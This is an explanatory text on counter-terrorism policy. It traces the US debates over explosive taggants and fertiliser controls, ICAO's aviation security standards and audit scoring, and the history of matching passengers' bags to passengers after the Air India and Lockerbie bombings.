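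## Why were gunpowder and fertiliser not marked after Oklahoma City?

Timothy McVeigh's truck bomb killed 168 people at a federal building in Oklahoma City on 19 April 1995. Its main ingredient was ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser. On 27 July 1996 a pipe bomb at the Atlanta Olympics killed one person and injured more than a hundred. It contained smokeless powder, which many American gun owners buy to load their own cartridges. The 1991 convention on plastic explosives covered neither material.

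American politicians considered two additives after Oklahoma City. Identification taggants in explosives and gunpowder would help police trace a bomb after it went off, and an inerting additive would stop fertiliser from exploding. Congress required neither. It did not require the fertiliser additive mainly because nobody had found one that worked. The obstacle for gunpowder was political at first, since Congress would not allow even a study.

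### A study instead of a requirement

In June 1995 the Senate voted to require taggants in dynamite and other commercial explosives. Gray's *Bomb Bill Rider Exempts Black Powder* reports that the sponsor, Dianne Feinstein, a California Democrat, exempted black and smokeless powder to win Republican votes. The National Rifle Association (NRA), the largest American gun lobby, opposed including these powders in the requirement. J. Weekly reports that Robert Barr, a first-term Republican from Georgia, led a successful House vote to strip the antiterrorism provisions from the bill.

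President Clinton signed the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act in April 1996. For plastic explosives, it supplied the domestic law that the United States needed to join the 1991 convention, which it did a year later. For other explosives, it replaced the Senate's requirement with a study by the Treasury. The text is in the National Academies' *Language of the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996*. The Treasury could draft regulations requiring taggants if the study showed that they:

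- would not endanger human life or safety;
- would substantially help investigators;
- would not substantially impair the explosives for lawful use;
- would not do substantial harm to the environment;
- would not cost more than they were worth.

Such regulations would take effect after 270 days unless Congress changed or blocked them, so taggants in dynamite could have become compulsory without another vote. The act excluded black and smokeless powder from both the study and any regulations, so making taggants compulsory in them would have required another vote.

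The Atlanta bomb exploded three months later. According to newspaper articles reprinted in the Congressional Record (1996), Clinton proposed a six-month, $25 million Treasury study that would include gunpowder, but said he would put taggants aside for the time being if Congress could not agree. Congress then ordered a separate study of the two powders by independent experts under the National Academy of Sciences. The NRA's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA (1999), wrote that the NRA had fought hard for an independent body. The amendment gave the Treasury no new power to require taggants in powder.

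### The trials of the 1970s

Congress had faced the same question in 1980. In the late 1970s the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF) sponsored trials of a taggant made by 3M, a tiny plastic chip with coloured layers that formed a code. One outer layer was magnetic and another glowed under ultraviolet light, which made the chips easier to find in debris. The National Research Council's *Containing the Threat from Illegal Bombings* (1998) reports that manufacturers produced more than 6 million pounds of tagged explosives, which miners and blasters used in their normal work.

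Some of the tagged explosive was used in a murder in May 1979, when an explosion in a co-worker's truck killed Robert Riffe. The Spokesman-Review reports that detectives found taggants in the wreckage and traced the explosive to a dealer in Martinsburg, West Virginia. A court convicted James McFillin that December. The investigators and prosecutors thought the taggants had been very helpful, but almost twenty years later people were still arguing about how much they had contributed to the conviction.

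Also in 1979, an explosion struck a plant in Arkansas that made boosters, the high-explosive charges that set off less sensitive explosives. In a lawsuit, one side blamed taggants and the other denied it, and they settled out of court. The National Research Council could not establish whether the explosion had involved any taggants, so the accident is poor evidence that they are dangerous.

Laboratory tests gave better grounds for concern. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical matters, reported in *Taggants in Explosives* (1980) that the 3M taggant reacted with one booster material and one brand of smokeless powder at high temperatures and high concentrations. The Aerospace Corporation, which ran the trials for ATF, replied that failing an extreme test did not demonstrate a hazard. Some manufacturers wanted the taggant treated as unsafe until 3M redesigned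 it. The manufacturers had the stronger case for these two products, because such tests use high concentrations deliberately, to allow for mixing errors and to reveal slow reactions that might otherwise take years in storage to appear. Tests on dynamite and black powder showed no such problem.

The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a basic programme of taggants and detection equipment would cost about $45 million a year. The most ambitious version would cost $268 million, partly because it included blasting agents, the cheap ammonium nitrate explosives that mines use in bulk. The office also warned that a programme that left out gunpowder would have limited value, because criminals could easily switch to pipe bombs. Feinstein's 1995 compromise therefore gave up much of what taggants could have achieved.

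The House Appropriations Committee decided that taggant technology was too immature to justify "either implementation or further research and development", and federal research stopped in 1981. Congress could instead have required taggants once they passed further tests, or paid for more research and decided later. According to the National Research Council's *Black and Smokeless Powders* (1998), ending the research left many questions unanswered about whether taggants were compatible with modern powders. By the 1990s the lack of test results was a technical obstacle that Congress had helped to create.

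### Switzerland's results

Switzerland made taggants compulsory in 1980 as part of a much wider explosives law. The law also required buyers to take a course, pass an examination and get a licence, and it set strict storage rules. The number of explosives retailers fell from almost 300 to fewer than 50. The law requires taggants in explosives made for blasting, including black powder for that purpose, but not in military explosives or sporting powder.

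At first, manufacturers had to use a different code for each product and batch. They made so many mistakes that after two years the government let each company use one code for everything it made. A company now changes its code every six months, or sooner if it reaches a production limit, which the National Research Council gives as 150 tons and ATF as 300 metric tons. The code identifies the manufacturer and roughly when the explosive was made, but often not the buyer, because the same code can appear in more than 50 products sold to as many as 300 distributors and users.

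Supporters of taggants relied heavily on Swiss figures for 1984 to 1994:

| Bombings | Number | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taggants found | 63 | 28 | 44% |
| No taggants found | 191 | 31 | 16% |

The difference is too large to be chance, but taggants need not have caused it. A bomber who used tagged explosive had obtained a commercial product from a tightly licensed market, and may also have left packaging or a traceable detonator. Someone who made a pipe bomb from sporting powder left fewer such leads. Swiss officials told ATF that there was no cause-and-effect relationship between taggants and the rate of prosecution. In 1996 they estimated that taggants had been among the evidence in about 15 prosecutions since the law began. Microtrace, which had taken over the 3M taggant, claimed that Swiss police had used it to trace explosives in more than 500 cases, but that count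 included cases of illegal possession.

No other country had copied the scheme by 1998. British officials thought they would have learned little more about Britain's major bombings from taggants. In Israel, attackers mostly used homemade explosives or explosives supplied by hostile states, neither of which would contain taggants.

### Gun owners, manufacturers, police and victims

Tom Wyld, an NRA spokesman, said tagged powder could cause a "catastrophic failure" in some guns and would bring a hazard into millions of homes. Larry Pratt of Gun Owners of America called taggants a hidden form of gun registration. Pratt had a point about records, because a code in smokeless powder can lead police to a buyer only if shops write down who bought each batch, and most American shops did not.

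The 1980 tests gave some support to the safety objection, at least for smokeless powder, but that was a reason to test taggants further, not to forbid a study. Charles Schumer, a Democratic congressman from New York, said a study would show if the tags were unsafe, and in a speech in the Congressional Record he blamed the NRA for the House's refusal to act. Some Republicans were also frustrated. Henry Hyde, a senior conservative, had argued with Barr for months to have gunpowder included, and said he did not want his party to be "the party of the militias".

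Explosives manufacturers worried more about money. Their trade association, the Institute of Makers of Explosives, called taggants a "hidden tax" of $700 million a year on mining and quarrying. Its president, Christopher Ronay, who had led the FBI's explosives unit, argued that the government should spend the money on detecting bombs instead. Gerald Fuller, a physicist who had worked on the Aerospace study, thought the companies really feared lawsuits if police traced a bomb to their products.

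That fear had some basis. Victims of the Oklahoma City bombing sued ICI Explosives, accusing it of selling explosive-grade ammonium nitrate as fertiliser, as Kramer describes in *Explosives*. They argued that a manufacturer should be held responsible for how it sold a dangerous product, even without taggants to identify it. In 1998 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case, ruling that the bombers' crime had caused the injuries.

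Police generally favoured taggants. Rex Davis, a former director of ATF, called them "a breakthrough technology". In 1980 explosives experts expected bombers to find untagged materials, while police thought most would not bother. The Office of Technology Assessment agreed with the police about most bombers but doubted that taggants would be much use against the most sophisticated ones. Taggants would probably have added little at Oklahoma City, where the FBI identified McVeigh within two days by tracing the rented truck.

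### The two studies of 1998

The National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academy of Sciences, published two reports in 1998. The first covered high explosives and fertiliser, and the second the two gunpowders. In both, the council advised against requiring identification taggants for the time being.

Cost was the main reason in the first report. Taggants would add 9 to 16.3 cents to the price of a pound of explosive, depending on particle size. This would raise the price of a premium dynamite by 6 to 11 per cent, but the price of a common blasting agent by 60 to 109 per cent. These figures leave out the cost of changing production lines and keeping records.

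American companies produced about 5 billion pounds of explosives a year, so taggants for all of them would have cost roughly $450 million to $815 million. The manufacturers' figure of $700 million is therefore plausible for a programme covering all explosives. But dynamite and similar sensitive explosives made up less than 5 per cent of production, and tagging only those would have cost at most about $41 million. The National Research Council acknowledged that this narrower programme would raise fewer problems but still advised against it, because few American bombers used commercial high explosives as their main charge.

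The report also listed concerns that taggants might persist in the environment, contaminate minerals used in ceramics or electronics, or turn up in building materials and confuse investigators at a later bombing. Switzerland's experience could not settle these questions because the country had no mining industry and a tiny explosives market. Recovering taggants after an explosion was also uncertain. In a May 1998 trial in Israel, which ATF took part in, investigators found nine readable Microtrace chips after one large test explosion and no glass taggants after another, although high winds had disturbed both sites.

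The report matched controls to the level of threat. The table lists the main options in the National Academies' summary.

| Threat from bombings | Additives in explosives | Fertiliser |
|---|---|---|
| As in 1998 | Detection agents in plastic explosives, as the 1991 convention requires; research on other additives | Packaged ammonium nitrate only in mixtures that cannot detonate, or with identification and sales records |
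| Increased | Taggants in packaged high explosives or detonators, if they pass all tests | Identification and sales records for bulk purchases too |
| Greatly increased | Possibly radioactive markers in detonators or explosives | Licences for sellers and permits for buyers; an inerting additive if researchers find one |

The gunpowder study's committee decided that bombs containing black or smokeless powder did too little harm to justify the cost of taggants and a new system of sales records, especially as nobody had fully tested a taggant in all types of powder. These bombs caused about 10 deaths, 100 injuries and $1 million in damage a year, and about six of the ten people killed had probably helped to make or deliver the bomb. The committee would reconsider if bombings became more serious, tests showed that taggants were safe and effective, and the benefits exceeded the costs.

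Detection agents would not have helped much either, because more than 90 per cent of deaths from these bombs happened in places without security screening. A marked plastic explosive has to pass through an airport to reach an aircraft, but a pipe bomb outside someone's house may never come near a detector.

This was a reasonable judgement given the casualties at the time, though it depended on poor data. ATF and the FBI kept separate bombing statistics that did not agree, a problem the Office of Technology Assessment had already noted in 1980. The conclusion also gave the NRA the result it wanted, though it was not based on gun rights. Politics explains why Congress excluded gunpowder from the first study, but by 1998 there was also an independent technical and economic case against compulsory taggants, and the Treasury never required them.

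### Controlling who buys fertiliser

Engineers had tried for decades to make ammonium nitrate fertiliser safe. A 1968 patent claimed that certain additives would stop it detonating. After Oklahoma City, Congress held hearings on the idea, but larger tests showed that the treated fertiliser could still explode. In Northern Ireland the authorities had fertiliser makers add limestone, but bombers found ways around it. The National Academies concluded that no known additive would work without seriously reducing the fertiliser's value to farmers.

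Controls on buyers did not depend on such a discovery. After Oklahoma City the industry started a voluntary programme called "Be Aware for America", which asked dealers to report suspicious purchases. The committee surveyed a few police agencies and found that they knew too little about the programme.

Congress passed the Secure Handling of Ammonium Nitrate Act in December 2007, more than twelve years after the bombing. The act requires the Department of Homeland Security to register sellers and buyers and check their names against a terrorist watch list. Sellers must also keep records. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fertilizer law seen as weak on security* (2007), the fertiliser industry supported the law, which was weaker than controls in Britain, Germany, Australia, Israel and Saudi Arabia. Bill Albright, a Defense Department consultant and former ATF employee, said it did not guarantee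 anyone's security. The law needed detailed regulations to work. The department proposed some in 2011 but did not complete them, and the register is still not operating in 2026.

The European Union has gone much further. Its Regulation 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, covers explosives precursors, the ordinary chemicals used to make homemade explosives. Members of the public cannot buy fertiliser with a high ammonium nitrate content, though governments may license them to buy some of the other restricted chemicals. Farmers and businesses can still buy what they need for their work, but sellers must check who they are and how they intend to use the chemicals. Sellers and online marketplaces must report suspicious transactions to the authorities within 24 hours.

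The EU's restricted list includes seven of the nine chemicals that the American committee named in 1998, and its controls resemble those the committee reserved for a higher level of threat. The European rules regulate the sale of dual-use chemicals instead of requiring an additive in fertiliser, so they avoid the technical problem that defeated inerting. The United States could do the same with existing technology, so its failure to finish the 2007 scheme is political and administrative.

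## How are worldwide aviation security rules written, updated and checked?

No parliament can legislate for every airport in the world, so ICAO puts technical rules in annexes to the Chicago Convention, which its Council can change without a new treaty. The Council adopted the security annex, Annex 17, on 22 March 1974, six months after the Rome meetings on hijacking had failed. Since 2002 ICAO has also audited governments to see whether they follow it.

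### Standards and recommended practices

ICAO's *Annex 17 — Aviation Security* (2022) contains two kinds of rule, standards and recommended practices. Governments undertake to conform to standards, which ICAO considers "necessary" for the safety or regularity of international flights, and to try to conform to recommended practices, which it considers only "desirable". One standard requires each state to set up procedures for sharing threat information with other states. Sharing its ICAO audit results with any government that requests them is a recommended practice.

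The standards are binding in a limited sense. Under Article 38 of the Chicago Convention, a state that cannot meet a standard may depart from it but must notify ICAO of the difference.

Some standards also leave governments a lot of discretion. States must apply security measures to domestic flights only "to the extent practicable", based on their own assessment of the risk. International Airport Review's *ICAO's evolving framework on aviation security* cites this reliance on local risk assessment as a reason security measures differ between countries.

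### One amendment, from proposal to application

Amendment 18 took less than eighteen months from proposal to application. ICAO's Aviation Security Panel, a group of specialists, proposed it at a meeting that ended on 4 June 2021, and the Council adopted it on 28 February 2022. The Chicago Convention requires a two-thirds majority of the Council to adopt an amendment, which then meant 24 of 36 members. It now means 27 of 40, because the Council gained four seats in November 2026, as ATC News' *Ethiopia, Indonesia, Oman and Türkiye elected to ICAO Council* (2026) reports.

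Governments then had until 18 July 2022 to object. Security Today's *Updated Aviation Security standards adopted by ICAO Council* reported that the amendment would take effect on that date, except for any part that a majority of member states had disapproved. ICAO had 193 members, so blocking it would have taken 97 objections, whereas five are enough to block a change to the annex on detection agents in plastic explosives. States had to apply the new rules from 18 November 2022, which gave them four more months to change their own regulations or tell ICAO how their rules would differ. Among other changes, the amendment added standards on detecting explosives in hold baggage and on airlines' security programmes. It produced the twelfth edition of Annex 17, which ICAO's auditors were still using in January 2026.

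ICAO also consults all its members before the Council votes. For Amendment 19, it sent them the draft on 12 December 2025. The Council adopted changes to Annex 17 at a session that ended on 26 June 2026, according to *Conclusion of the 238th ICAO Council Session*, by Italy's Representation to ICAO.

European governments had a practical reason to support Amendment 19. Under one-stop security, states accept each other's checks, so connecting passengers and their bags need not be screened again. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2026) explains that Annex 17 allowed this for passengers and bags but not for aircraft checks. European states that skipped duplicate aircraft checks could therefore get a negative finding in an ICAO audit. The amendment removes this problem by changing the rule to fit the practice. That is reasonable if the first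 airport's checks are good enough, but someone still has to verify them.

### Faster than a treaty

The Council has acted quickly after major attacks. It adopted Amendment 7 six months after Lockerbie, and states had to apply it from November 1989, more than eight years before the convention on plastic explosives took effect. It adopted Amendment 10, whose subjects included domestic flights and cockpit protection, less than three months after September 11. That amendment applied from 1 July 2002, sixteen years before the Beijing Convention entered into force.

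Security standards can be adopted faster than treaties partly because they commit states to less. Governments can depart from a standard later by notifying ICAO, so they have less reason to fight over it. They cannot drop the duties in a treaty they have ratified that way, and a treaty that creates a new crime also requires changes to national criminal law.

### What the auditors examine

Before 2002, ICAO had no regular way to find out whether governments were following Annex 17. It launched the Universal Security Audit Programme that year in response to September 11. After auditing states from 2002 to 2007 and again from 2008 to 2013, it concluded that "one size fits all" auditing was not always effective, according to ICAO's *USAP CMA Activities*. Since 2015 it has used what it calls continuous monitoring, basing the type and frequency of audits on the risk in each country.

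ICAO's *The Universal Security Audit Programme* (2026), a presentation for government officials, illustrates the method with invented countries. In these examples the risk value is the product of three scores:

risk = threat × vulnerability × opportunity

The threat score comes from a United Nations assessment of conflict, unrest and terrorism. The vulnerability score depends on factors such as earlier audit results and security incidents, and the opportunity score depends on the number of passengers and international flights. The invented state of Adoradéa scores 4 × 11 × 7 = 308, so ICAO would audit it every three years. Noland has heavy traffic but an excellent audit record, and scores 2 × 3 × 10 = 60, so ICAO would audit it every nine years. ICAO would audit a state scoring below 50 every ten years.

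Auditors examine 93 of the 95 standards in Annex 17, and 23 security-related standards in Annex 9, which deals with border formalities. In some audits they only review documents, while in others they visit government offices and watch security staff at work in selected airports. ICAO's November 2025 audit of Thailand covered the civil aviation authority, immigration and customs offices, two airports and an air traffic control centre, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *ICAO audit shows strong improvement in Thailand’s aviation security standards* (2025).

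### How ICAO calculates the scores

Auditors work through a list of questions, grouped under eight "critical elements" of a national security system. Ibiyemi (2024), in *Nigeria’s performance in latest ICAO USAP-CMA audit declines to 71.04%*, gives the formula for each element:

effective implementation = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions

If 50 questions apply to a state and auditors mark 40 satisfactory, it scores 80 per cent for that element. The overall score, which ICAO calls the sustainability indicator, is the average of all eight. ICAO's *USAP-CMA Activity Process Audit Report* (2026) includes these results for an imaginary state:

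| Critical element | Score |
|---|---|
| Aviation security legislation | 100% |
| Security programmes and regulations | 78% |
| National authority and its responsibilities | 88% |
| Staff qualifications and training | 79% |
| Technical guidance, tools and security-critical information | 84% |
| Certification and approval | 70% |
| Quality control | 58% |
| Resolution of security concerns | 66% |
| Average | about 78% |

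The average weights each element equally, so good legislation can make up for poor inspections. This imaginary state passes ICAO's 75 per cent benchmark even though it scores only 58 per cent for quality control, which includes inspecting and testing security at its own airports. ICAO also calculates a separate score for compliance with the Annex 17 standards.

ICAO (2025) reported to its Assembly that, at the end of 2024, the worldwide average was 72.01 per cent on the sustainability indicator and 70.65 per cent for compliance with Annex 17. Quality control was the weakest element, at 55.6 per cent. Only 87 states, or 45 per cent of ICAO's members, scored above 75 per cent. ICAO wants 65 per cent of states to reach that level by 2027, which would take almost forty more states, and 80 per cent by 2030.

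Scores can also go out of date. Nigeria scored 96.3 per cent in June 2015 but only 71.04 per cent in its next reported audit, in 2024. Changes in the audit questions may explain part of the fall. But if a country's security can decline that much in nine years, the intervals between audits for states like Noland look long.

### When auditors find an immediate danger

ICAO has a faster procedure for the worst failures, which the Council approved in 2010. A "significant security concern" exists when a government lets flights continue even though a critical control, such as passenger screening or airport access, is so poor that it creates an immediate risk to international aviation. The procedure has these steps:

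1. The auditors tell the government about the problem before they leave.
2. A committee at ICAO decides within 15 days whether to confirm the concern.
3. If it does, the government has up to 15 days to correct the problem.
4. If the government fails to do so, ICAO tells all member states through a secure website that the concern exists, but gives no details.
5. After three months, ICAO adds which area of security the concern relates to.

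ICAO removes the notice only after sending a team to check that the government has solved the problem. ICAO's review board, chaired by the Secretary General, follows these cases and can refer a state to the Council for "possible further action".

Between 2022 and 2024, governments dealt with 17 preliminary concerns before ICAO disclosed them. This suggests that many will act quickly to avoid disclosure, although some may not have known about the problem. Disclosure seems to work less well on governments that miss the deadline. Over the same period, ICAO confirmed ten new concerns and recorded only four as resolved. At the end of 2024, 11 states had a total of 24 open concerns.

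### Who sees the results

Only the audited government and ICAO staff who need a full audit report can read it. ICAO's *Limited Transparency and Significant Security Concerns* explains that other governments see two charts for each state, one for the eight critical elements and one for compliance with Annex 17. This is more than they saw in the first round of audits, when ICAO kept all the results confidential.

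Passengers usually learn a country's score only if someone there publicises it. Governments tend to do so when the news is good, as Oman's CAA did in *Oman Records Strong Performance in Aviation Security Compliance* (2025). ICAO encourages this by publicly praising countries that improve. *ICAO acknowledges progress in safety and security practices in 14 countries* (Bielby, 2025) reports one such announcement.

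The case for secrecy is that a published list of weak airports would help attackers choose a target. This argument is convincing for detailed findings, such as a checkpoint that misses weapons. It is weaker for a national average, which would barely help an attacker but could help voters and travellers press a government to improve. ICAO is more open about safety, which covers accidents, than about security. Its 2025 report named the six countries with unresolved safety concerns, including Russia and Ecuador, but gave only the number of countries with security concerns.

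### Good rules on paper

A government can have good laws and still run poor checkpoints. ICAO's Assembly raised this problem in 2016, when it asked for a review to make sure the audits gave reliable information about security "on the ground". By the end of 2025, ICAO had carried out 268 audits under continuous monitoring. Auditors did 63 of them from documents alone, without examining airport operations.

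The other 205 audits took place on site, and a document review is a cheap way to check whether a state has corrected its regulations. But ICAO announces each year's audit schedule the previous June, so governments can prepare staff and airports well in advance. An audit may therefore be better evidence of what a country can do for two weeks than of what it does on an ordinary day. National inspectors can arrive unannounced, which makes the low worldwide score for quality control especially worrying.

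### Countries without enough inspectors

Many governments lack the staff to do this work. According to the 2025 report, 39 per cent of audited states do not have enough qualified inspectors with the legal power to enforce the rules, and 48 per cent have not ensured that everyone who screens passengers or bags is certified. The report also found that 61 per cent have no proper method of assessing risk, which undermines Annex 17 because its standards rely on governments to adjust security to the risks they face.

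ICAO's leaders acknowledge in *Honouring the victims of 9/11* that not all states can meet the standards and that gaps in one country can affect the whole system (Onuma and Salazar, 2026). ICAO offers training and technical assistance, and regional bodies also help. For example, the European Civil Aviation Conference offers its members free five-day audits, which they can use to prepare for a visit from ICAO, according to its catalogue (ECAC, 2026).

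ICAO's capacity is also limited. It carried out 84 audits from 2022 to 2024, a rate that would cover all its members about once every seven years. The audit programme increasingly depends on voluntary contributions, and states have asked to postpone about 30 per cent of the audits. Many requests came too late for ICAO to audit another country instead.

### Can anyone penalise a government that fails?

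ICAO cannot fine a government or close an airport. If a state keeps postponing audits or fails to submit a plan to fix its problems, ICAO refers it to the review board, and then possibly to the Council. Harsher penalties might persuade governments that neglect security they can afford to improve it. They would do little for a country without trained inspectors, and might make it less willing to let auditors in.

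Individual governments can impose penalties by restricting flights. Since 1985, US law has required the government to assess security at foreign airports that American airlines use or from which foreign airlines fly to the United States. The assessments must use at least the standards in Annex 17. The FAA originally did these assessments, and the Transportation Security Administration now does them.

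If an airport fails, the United States tells the foreign government what needs to change. If security hasn't improved enough after 90 days, the United States must publish the airport's name and make airlines warn their passengers, and it can restrict or ban flights. It can act immediately if passengers are in danger. In 1993 the United States suspended flights to and from Lagos, Nigeria, because of poor security at the airport, and kept the ban for years.

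These inspections partly enforce Annex 17, which ICAO cannot enforce itself. They also avoid much of France's legal objection to the Bonn Declaration, because Annex 17 recommends that states include a security clause in each of their air agreements. Many such clauses allow one government to restrict the other's airlines if the two governments cannot settle a security dispute.

The risk of losing a route matters most to countries whose airlines or tourist industry depend on the American market, and much less to those with no direct flights to the United States. One-stop security also rewards countries whose checks others trust, because they can offer passengers quicker connections, but a government must already have good controls to qualify. Neither incentive has much effect on the poorest countries with few international routes, yet a passenger or bag from one of their airports can still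 connect to a flight elsewhere.

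## How did bombs in suitcases and bottles change what passengers may bring?

The two deadliest aircraft bombings of the 1980s both involved a connecting bag. On 22 June 1985 a man in Vancouver checked in a suitcase for a Canadian Pacific flight to Toronto. He had no confirmed seat on the Air India flight leaving Toronto that evening, but an airline agent broke company procedures by tagging the suitcase for transfer to that flight, and it travelled without him.

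Early the next morning a bomb in the suitcase destroyed Air India Flight 182 off Ireland, killing all 329 people on board. Less than an hour earlier, another suitcase from Vancouver had exploded at Narita airport, near Tokyo, on its way to an Air India flight to Bangkok. The explosion killed two baggage handlers and injured four other people. Public Safety Canada's *Lessons to be learned* cites a judge's finding that the plotters included members of what became known as Babbar Khalsa, a Sikh group that wanted an independent homeland in Punjab.

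The Government of Canada's *Le vol 182 d'Air India* (2010), the report of a public inquiry, describes the weak security that the first suitcase passed through. Air India knew that it faced a serious threat, but its X-ray machine at Toronto broke down that day, and staff switched to a hand-held detector that had already failed to find explosives in tests. The inquiry concluded that bag matching would probably have prevented the bombing. Under bag matching, an airline refuses to carry a checked bag unless its owner is on board or security staff have cleared it separately. KLM and Canadian Pacific had already matched bags in Canada in 1984 after a bomb threat.

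### How bag matching works

In the simplest version, passengers point out their bags beside the aircraft before handlers load them. Large airports need a system of records:

1. At check-in, the airline gives each bag a tag number and records it under the passenger's name and flight.
2. At the gate, staff record who boards.
3. Before departure, staff or a computer compare the bags for the hold with the passengers on board.
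4. If a bag has no passenger, staff page the owner and check whether he or she is on the aircraft after all.
5. If they can't find the owner, handlers remove the bag, or security staff search it before letting it fly.
6. When a bag changes aircraft, the next airline repeats the comparison.

At Toronto, this comparison would have shown Air India that the suitcase from Vancouver belonged to nobody on its flight.

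Matching bags to passengers checks only whether a bag's owner is on the plane, so it cannot stop a bomber who is willing to die or a passenger who is carrying a bomb without knowing it. In April 1986, El Al security staff at Heathrow found a bomb in the bag of a pregnant Irish woman whose fiancé had deceived her. She was about to board, so her bag would have passed a matching check.

### The international rule and its gaps

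Canada wanted ICAO to ban any bag from flying without its owner. The International Air Transport Association (IATA) supported matching bags to passengers but objected to an absolute ban. Bags often get separated from their owners for innocent reasons, such as an airline sending one to the wrong city. IATA wanted airlines to be allowed to forward these bags after a thorough search, and ICAO agreed.

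The standard ICAO adopted was weaker than either of them had intended. It required governments to stop airlines from carrying the bags of passengers who had checked in but not boarded, unless the bags had gone through security controls. But the man from Vancouver had never checked in for Air India 182, so the new standard would not have covered his suitcase. Some governments, under pressure from their airlines, also accepted an X-ray taken before anyone noticed that the passenger was missing. The standard's supporters had meant staff to examine the bag after discovering it was unaccompanied.

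The Government of Canada report attributes these weaknesses to ICAO's habit of seeking consensus, which favours wording that even the poorest members can accept. The bombing still led to a major revision of Annex 17. The March 1986 edition had 35 standards, up from 13.

### Why the suitcase reached Pan Am 103

The standard on matching bags to passengers took effect in December 1987, but ICAO delayed its application until April 1989 because automated systems were not ready. Pan Am Flight 103 exploded in December 1988, a few months before the international rule applied.

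Pan Am, however, already had to follow a stricter American rule. Since November 1985 the FAA had required American airlines at high-risk airports to match every checked bag to a passenger and to search any unaccompanied bag by hand. By late 1988 it classed all European airports as high-risk. Britain had its own matching requirement for international flights.

Rodney Wallis, IATA's director of security at the time, told the Canadian inquiry that Pan Am's managers in Frankfurt had stopped matching bags to passengers to save money. The airline X-rayed bags from other airlines instead, though specialists knew that X-ray machines were poor at finding plastic explosives. According to Wallis, the man operating the machine on 21 December had worked as a cleaner for Pan Am earlier that year and had no training on the equipment. At Heathrow, staff moved the bags from Frankfurt to the larger aircraft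 bound for New York, again without matching them to passengers.

The FAA did not know that Pan Am had stopped matching bags from other carriers to passengers. Its inspector in Frankfurt noted in October 1988 that the airline had no reliable way to track these bags, but reported that it met the minimum requirements. Wallis represented the airline industry and might have been expected to blame regulators more. Two official inquiries support the main points of Wallis's account. A Scottish fatal accident inquiry found that relying on X-rays for these bags had contributed to the deaths. A US presidential commission concluded that stricter matching could have stopped an unaccompanied bag at Frankfurt. *Aviation Security*, by the group Victims of Pan Am Flight 103, lists the commission's findings and adds that Pan Am's lapses and the FAA's failure to enforce its rules continued for nine months after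 the bombing.

Pan Am's baggage policy is now part of the American case against Masud, the Libyan accused of making the bomb. At a hearing on 30 July 2026, lawyers argued over a telex in which Pan Am told staff that when a passenger failed to appear, "into the belly of the plane the baggage goes". Combs reports in *Lockerbie bombing* that prosecutors consider the telex crucial evidence of the security gap Masud allegedly used. Judge Friedrich agreed to admit only part of the telex.

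The telex is good evidence of Pan Am's attitude to unaccompanied bags, but it doesn't fully explain the bombing because it deals only with passengers who had booked and did not turn up. According to the prosecution, the suitcase from Malta never had a passenger, a situation that ICAO's standard had also failed to cover.

### Reform without matching

The Los Angeles Times' *Airline Security Still Lax, GAO Charges* reports that a year after the Lockerbie bombing, the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, still found "fundamental deficiencies" in American airlines' security. The GAO blamed the FAA for failing to set adequate training standards for foreign airports where the airlines did their own screening. A presidential commission made 64 recommendations in May 1990, including compulsory bag matching and criminal record checks for airport employees.

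Congress passed the Aviation Security Improvement Act that November. The act created senior security posts in the Department of Transportation and the FAA, required background checks on some airport workers and expanded research into explosives detection. It also barred the FAA from making airlines install detection machines until tests designed with outside experts showed they worked under realistic conditions. This was a sensible protection against buying poor equipment, but no machine passed until December 1994. American airlines still didn't have to match bags to passengers on domestic flights.

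Europe moved faster than the United States. In 1989 Britain asked ICAO to require explosives screening for every checked bag, and it began introducing this screening at home well before most other countries. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *It's up to government to put safety over profit* contrasts European governments, which required airlines to match bags to passengers and quickly bought detection equipment, with American airlines, which resisted both measures because of cost and delay.

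Airports did not reliably follow ICAO's rules. ICAO added further requirements on matching bags to passengers six months after Lockerbie, but the Government of Canada report states that only a few countries had started matching even by the late 1990s. However, INFORMS's *O.R. STUDY* (2001), a summary of research on matching, describes it as the policy on all international flights. Both can be true if many governments had adopted the policy without enforcing it.

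### The trial of 1997

American airlines argued that matching bags to passengers would cause chaos at hub airports, where thousands of people change aircraft within an hour or two. The dispute revived in July 1996, when TWA Flight 800 exploded off New York and many people at first suspected a bomb. Investigators eventually blamed fuel vapour.

In May 1997 researchers working with the FAA tested the airlines' claim. Eleven airlines matched bags for two weeks on about 8,000 domestic flights carrying nearly 750,000 passengers. *Safe At Home?* (Barnett, Shumsky and colleagues, 2001) used the results to estimate what would happen if every domestic flight did the same. About one flight in seven would leave late because of matching, by an average of seven minutes, or about one minute when averaged over all flights. Airlines would have to cancel almost no flights.

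By the time the study appeared, a computer was selecting about 5 per cent of passengers for matching. INFORMS gives the figures for extending it to everyone:

| Passengers whose bags airlines match | Average delay per flight | Cost per passenger boarding |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, chosen by computer | 15 seconds | 20 cents |
| All | 1 minute | 40 cents |

Matching bags to all passengers, rather than to 5 per cent of them, would have covered twenty times as many people for only twice the cost. *Positive Passenger Baggage Match* (Barnett, 1997), a set of preliminary notes, explains that an airline needs much the same software and boarding-pass readers in either case. The work of removing bags does fall in proportion to the number of passengers matched. Barnett estimated that staff would try to remove a bag from about 4.5 per cent of flights under full matching, but from about one flight in 450 if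 they matched 5 per cent of passengers.

The trial covered only about 4 per cent of domestic flights, and results from two weeks of special effort may not hold over years of routine operation. The researchers acknowledged this and tried to account for delays that spread from one flight to the next. Their estimates would have to be wrong by a large factor to support the airlines' predictions of severe disruption.

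Barnett was more cautious about the benefits. He said nobody knew how many bombings full matching would prevent, just as nobody knew how many poisonings tamper-proof packaging had prevented. But he thought many passengers would accept an extra 45 seconds and 20 cents for a chance of greater safety. The United States kept the 5 per cent system until September 2001.

### From matching bags to screening them

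The September 11 attacks led Congress to tighten baggage screening, even though the hijackers did not put bombs in their luggage. The Aviation and Transportation Security Act, passed in November 2001, gave airlines until 18 January 2002 to start checking every bag by matching it to a passenger, searching it by hand, or using dogs or another approved method. It gave the government until the end of 2002 to have enough explosives detection machines to screen them all.

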